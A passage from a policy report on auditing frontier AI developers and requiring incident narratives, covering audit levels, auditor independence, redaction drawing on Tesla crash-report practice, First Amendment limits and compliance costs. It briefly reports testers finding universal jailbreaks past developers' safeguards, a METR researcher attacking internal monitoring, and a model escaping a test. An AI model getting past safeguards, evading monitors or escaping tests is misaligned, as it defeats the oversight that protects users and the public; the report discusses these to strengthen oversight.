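| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The levels are useful because two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, and a developer could not honestly advertise the weaker audit as equivalent to the stronger one. For example, an AAL-1 auditor that found no undisclosed incidents might have read only the logs the company selected, while an AAL-4 auditor would have established that no other logs existed.

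Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer might update its model a week after an annual audit, and the audit would then cover a system that nobody uses any more. They propose combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident.

The four records would help an auditor reach the higher levels. With a register of evaluations and an independent list of computing jobs, for example, the auditor would no longer have to take the company's word for which tests it had run. Without such records, even a large team of auditors would depend on the company's own account.

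### What would still be missing

The most serious gap is the lack of accepted standards. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California requires widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Accountants have professional standards for examining a company's claims, but these cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, not whether 700 agents in one attack count as one incident or 700. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thinks safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, according to CIO Dive.

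Another weakness is that the developer pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the two to hold a financial interest in each other or to make the fee depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that would make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and a body modeled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Illinois may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. A state could choose the auditors itself and pay them from similar fees, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

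Few people have the skills to audit AI developers, and many of them work or have worked for one. California bars anyone from auditing work in which they had a significant role during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of a job offer afterward. A stricter rule might have left too few qualified auditors.

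AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could do the audits, or that startups might. AVERI does not intend to do them itself. At its launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff over two years.

Counting will also leave many of the most important claims unsettled. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that auditors of AI companies have to assess complex judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. The law firm also warns its clients that an audit report could show regulators where they have fallen short. That would help regulators, but it gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep doubts out of writing.

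An auditor can still check how a developer reached a judgement, for instance whether staff defined "low" risk before they saw the results, but it should not then certify that the risk is low. It could give a formal opinion on the counts and publish a reasoned review of the judgement. METR published a review of this kind when it accepted Anthropic's conclusions but explained why the evidence for them was inadequate.

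## What are the objections to requiring narratives, and how strong are they?

Critics object that candid accounts give away secrets, that US governments cannot force companies to express opinions, that small firms cannot afford the paperwork, and that a duty to report problems discourages developers from looking for them. The cost objection is weak against current state laws, which exempt small companies from most duties. The other three are good reasons to draft a requirement carefully, but not to reject one.

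### Do candid accounts give too much away?

Charnock and colleagues describe how a rival could use an account of a developer's internal models to learn of a large training run long before the release, or to copy a new way of using models in research. A rival that learned a competitor had moved much of its compute to internal research might feel compelled to do the same, which would speed up a race that the disclosure was meant to make safer. An attacker could search the account for the kinds of behavior that the developer's monitors miss.

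They would deal with most of this by publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a developer could publish the relative change in its compute use and keep the number of chip-hours confidential.

Keeping the details from everyone would also make models less secure. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and US government testers non-public versions of the software that blocks dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past it, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

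Developers would like to hide some information that is embarrassing but not secret. Charnock and colleagues concede that a summary can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices worrying, but that risk is hardly a reason to keep those practices from the regulator.

Any system of redaction depends on who decides what is secret, as US crash reports show. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to report certain crashes if an automated or driver-assist system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. They have five days to report the most serious crashes. The form has fixed fields and a narrative.

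A company can claim confidentiality for only three entries: the narrative, the system's version, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for. It must put brackets around the passages of the narrative that it considers confidential and justify the claim in a separate request. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow. The agency still receives the full text, so redactions limit only what the public can read.

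Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assist crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have redacted essentially none of theirs. Tesla files about 85 percent of all such reports, so the public can't read what happened in most of the crashes. Lambert thinks Tesla's high share may simply reflect how many miles its customers drive with these systems on.

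The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the records. In March 2026 a federal court ruled that the agency could withhold Tesla's narratives and version data, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The court did not accept NHTSA's case for withholding other manufacturers' information. Tesla had argued that publication would let competitors learn at little cost what it had spent heavily to find out, The Drive reported.

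The court considered how Tesla itself usually treated the information, not what the rest of the industry did. It also found that Tesla had reasonably relied on NHTSA's practice of "routinely" granting its requests. This reasoning shows a risk for anyone drafting an AI law, because a company that redacts everything from the start, under a regulator that allows it, strengthens its legal case for continuing to do so.

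Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives give some idea of what full redaction conceals. In May 2026 the company removed the redactions from all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so Tesla had been hiding evidence largely in its own favor. But in two cases a person driving the car remotely had crashed it, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade.

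The form already had a field for the type of driver. In its earlier reports, Tesla left it blank or listed an operator inside the car, according to Electrek (2026), so readers could learn of the remote drivers only from the narratives. When a third remotely driven car crashed, in Houston, Tesla filled in the field correctly. A fixed field would have been enough in all three cases if Tesla had always completed it correctly.

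Fields can't always replace the narrative text. Lambert used the unredacted fields, such as the city, time and speed, to match reports with crashes in the local news. These matches show which crash a report describes, but not why the car behaved as it did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two occupied Teslas with driver assist on were stationary in live traffic lanes when the fatal crashes happened, and that Tesla redacted the reasons.

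California gives AI developers more freedom to redact than NHTSA gives carmakers, because a developer's redactions usually hide the passage from the state as well as from the public. A better rule would require developers to send the regulator the full text and would list in advance the facts they may not redact from the public version, such as what happened, when, who was harmed and how staff responded. NHTSA similarly announced that it would publish all but two of its fixed fields.

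Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the workings of a safeguard or the plans for an unannounced model, but not to withhold a whole account because one paragraph is sensitive, or to keep the cause of an incident from the regulator. The regulator would need strong security of its own, because its descriptions of every developer's weaknesses would attract attackers.

### Can a government force a company to express an opinion?

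Sending a report confidentially to the regulator does not answer the constitutional objection, because the First Amendment protects companies against some kinds of compelled speech even when the government is the only reader. Perault makes the constitutional case in *AI Model Facts* on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He explains that a government can generally make a business disclose commercial information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. Courts demand a much stronger justification for other kinds of compelled speech.

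Perault relies on two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged AB 587, a California law that required large platforms to post their terms of service and report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. The reports had to cover how a platform defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, what it did about such content, and how many posts it had flagged in each category.

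The court found that X was likely to win against these parts of the law because they forced a company to "express a view" on politically contested subjects and went further than the state needed to inform consumers. California settled in February 2025. It accepted that the challenged reporting provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed not to enforce them, but platforms still had to post their terms of service. The provisions it gave up included counts of flagged posts, so a government can't avoid the problem just by asking for numbers if the categories are contested.

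In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court held that the state could not make online businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk that their services might expose children to harmful material. This case is the more difficult one for AI laws, because a safety framework also requires a company to give its opinion of a risk and explain how it will reduce it.

Perault argues that many proposed AI disclosures would fail for the same reasons, because predictions about future harm are subjective and politically charged. Experts do disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. But neither ruling concerned an AI law, and much of a good account describes past events. The table shows roughly which parts are most open to legal challenge.

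| Part of the account | What the developer has to state | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, dates, test conditions and scores | Facts about its product | Low, if the categories are technical |
| Course of an incident and the response to it | Facts about past events | Low |
| Why staff raised a time limit or restarted a run | The reasons they had at the time | Moderate |
| How likely a catastrophe is | A prediction on a contested subject | High |
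| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A value judgement | Highest |

This is a problem because the case for requiring prose is strongest for reasons and judgements. The middle row partly solves it. A developer that writes "we raised the limit because the logs showed the model was still making progress" is reporting its own past decision, and somebody could check the statement against the logs and staff messages. The law would not force the developer to say whether AI is dangerous.

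SB 53 also differs from the social media law in that it concerns deaths, injuries and property damage rather than politically contested categories. US companies have had to explain their financial results for decades, so requiring an explanation isn't automatically unconstitutional. The comparison has limits, because those companies are selling shares to the people who read their explanations, and a court might not regard a public safety report as commercial speech at all.

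Developers that already publish detailed frameworks have little reason to sue. xAI, which has the same controlling owner as X, is a more likely challenger. In December 2025 it sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued in part that the law compels speech.

A legislature can prepare for such a case by putting the factual questions in one section and the judgements in another, so that a court can strike down the second and leave the first. It can also ask for the judgements that staff recorded. A requirement to "state your threshold, when you set it, what the model scored and what you decided" is safer than one to "explain whether your model poses a catastrophic risk". If courts extended *NetChoice* to AI, states could probably no longer demand forecasts and assessments of acceptability, but they should still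 be able to require accounts of test conditions, departures from a plan and incidents. EU law isn't subject to the First Amendment, so the AI Office could keep asking for forecasts.

### Can small companies afford it?

Perault also objects that a broad mandate would burden startups far more than their larger rivals. A company that faces penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures has to spend money checking them. A large platform has lawyers and a policy team for this, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. If 50 states each required something different, a startup would divert its few engineers to compliance, and the market would become more concentrated.

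This is a serious objection to a rule that covers every developer, but the state laws apply only above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is expensive to reach. In the earlier example, a training run of about that size used 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone would cost $144 million. Even a startup that spent that much would be exempt from most of the duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

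The objection is stronger in Europe. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million at the same rental price, and the Act has no revenue threshold for these duties. A startup could spend that much on a single model after one good funding round. Falling chip prices will also bring smaller companies over both compute thresholds unless lawmakers raise them.

Perault does not estimate what compliance would cost. A deliberately high guess for a large developer might be 20 people working full time on disclosure at $500,000 each a year, or $10 million in total. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers, but a company with $10 million in revenue could not afford it.

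As an alternative, Perault proposes AI Model Facts, a short fact sheet that a developer would publish with each new base model, meaning a model that other companies can build on. It could contain:

- the date on which the model's training data ends
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

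A startup could produce this disclosure in an afternoon, and a customer could read it in a minute. It is close to the seven basic items that California's SB 53 already requires of smaller frontier developers. Perault's version has no minimum size, so it would cover many small companies that SB 53 does not.

The six items would do little to help a regulator. None would show that a model had escaped from a test or that a developer had restarted a run without meeting its own conditions. The benchmark scores could mislead, as GPT-6 Astra's did when readers didn't know which harness had produced them. Perault expects competition to encourage companies to publish more than the minimum, and some do. But developers have also weakened voluntary commitments without announcing it.

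The strongest part of the cost objection is about duplication. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonization between states critical to reducing the burden on developers. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical laws, but each has its own office and can add its own forms. They could agree to accept one report, with a short supplement where their laws differ. Because of the cost, regulators shouldn't require long narratives from small developers or make large ones write the same account four times. But a company that has spent $144 million on a training run should still have to explain how the run went.

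### Will developers stop looking for problems?

A developer can report only what it knows, so it can avoid having to report a problem by not looking for it. Carmakers have a similar opportunity because, as Consumer Reports points out in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a company's duty to report a crash begins only when it receives notice of the facts.

Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its BlueCruise driver-assist system, but had not designed this system to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. A company that wanted to avoid learning about crashes could have used the same arrangement, though this doesn't show that Ford avoided the information on purpose.

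An invented example shows when a reporting duty would discourage testing. A developer can run a $1 million test for a fault that it thinks is 20 percent likely to be present. If the test finds the fault, the developer can fix it for $5 million. If the developer doesn't test and the fault is present, there is a 10 percent chance that it causes an accident costing the developer $200 million. Reporting a fault would cost the developer another $15 million in delays, penalties and lost customers.

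| Rule | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Duty to report faults it finds | $5 million | $4 million | No |
| Same duty, with protection that cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Same duty, no protection, and a certain $3 million fine for skipping the test | $5 million | $7 million | Yes |

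In this example, the duty to report would lead the developer to skip the test if reporting a fault cost it more than $10 million. The regulator would then receive no report, and nobody would fix the fault. Even if every developer that skipped the test had to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million, the fine would only make skipping the test as costly as running it.

The last two rows show the main remedies. A legislature can require the search itself by specifying which tests a developer must run and how much of its models' activity it must monitor. Consumer Reports proposes a similar rule for cars, under which any manufacturer that can receive data or monitor its vehicles' performance would have to identify and report incidents. OpenAI wants California to adopt a similar monitoring duty. But required tests can become outdated, and a developer could run them with little effort, so the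 regulator also has to examine how hard the developer tried.

A broad definition of notice also helps. NHTSA's definition covers media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified them, so a company can't delay its report by delaying its own inquiry. The agency still has to enforce the rule. In September 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) told Tesla that the agency was investigating many reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

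The other remedy is a safe harbor for those who report a problem promptly and honestly. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has provided one in US aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their license. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

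The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but many people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA's system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This is good evidence that people report more readily to a body that can't penalize them, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. The system also supplements a separate duty to report accidents.

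Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which company a report described. Even if a state waived its own fines, customers could still leave and victims could still sue.

The safe harbor that GovAI proposes for AI developers could include several of aviation's conditions. It might waive penalties for the failure a developer reports, and for an early explanation that turns out to be an honest mistake. It should not cover a developer that hid evidence, reported only after a journalist called, or failed to fix a fault it had already reported. The first notice could stay confidential briefly, so that a developer could admit not knowing the cause without alarming its customers.

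Such protection might also reduce boilerplate, because lawyers will remove any admission they expect the regulator to use as evidence. But the fear of lawsuits also makes companies disclose bad news. A legislature should therefore keep penalties for false statements and omissions, but reduce penalties for problems that a developer discloses voluntarily and early.

A duty to report only what a developer discovers could leave the public less safe than no duty. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring developers to look for problems as well as report them, and by making the consequences milder for admitting a problem early than for having it discovered later.
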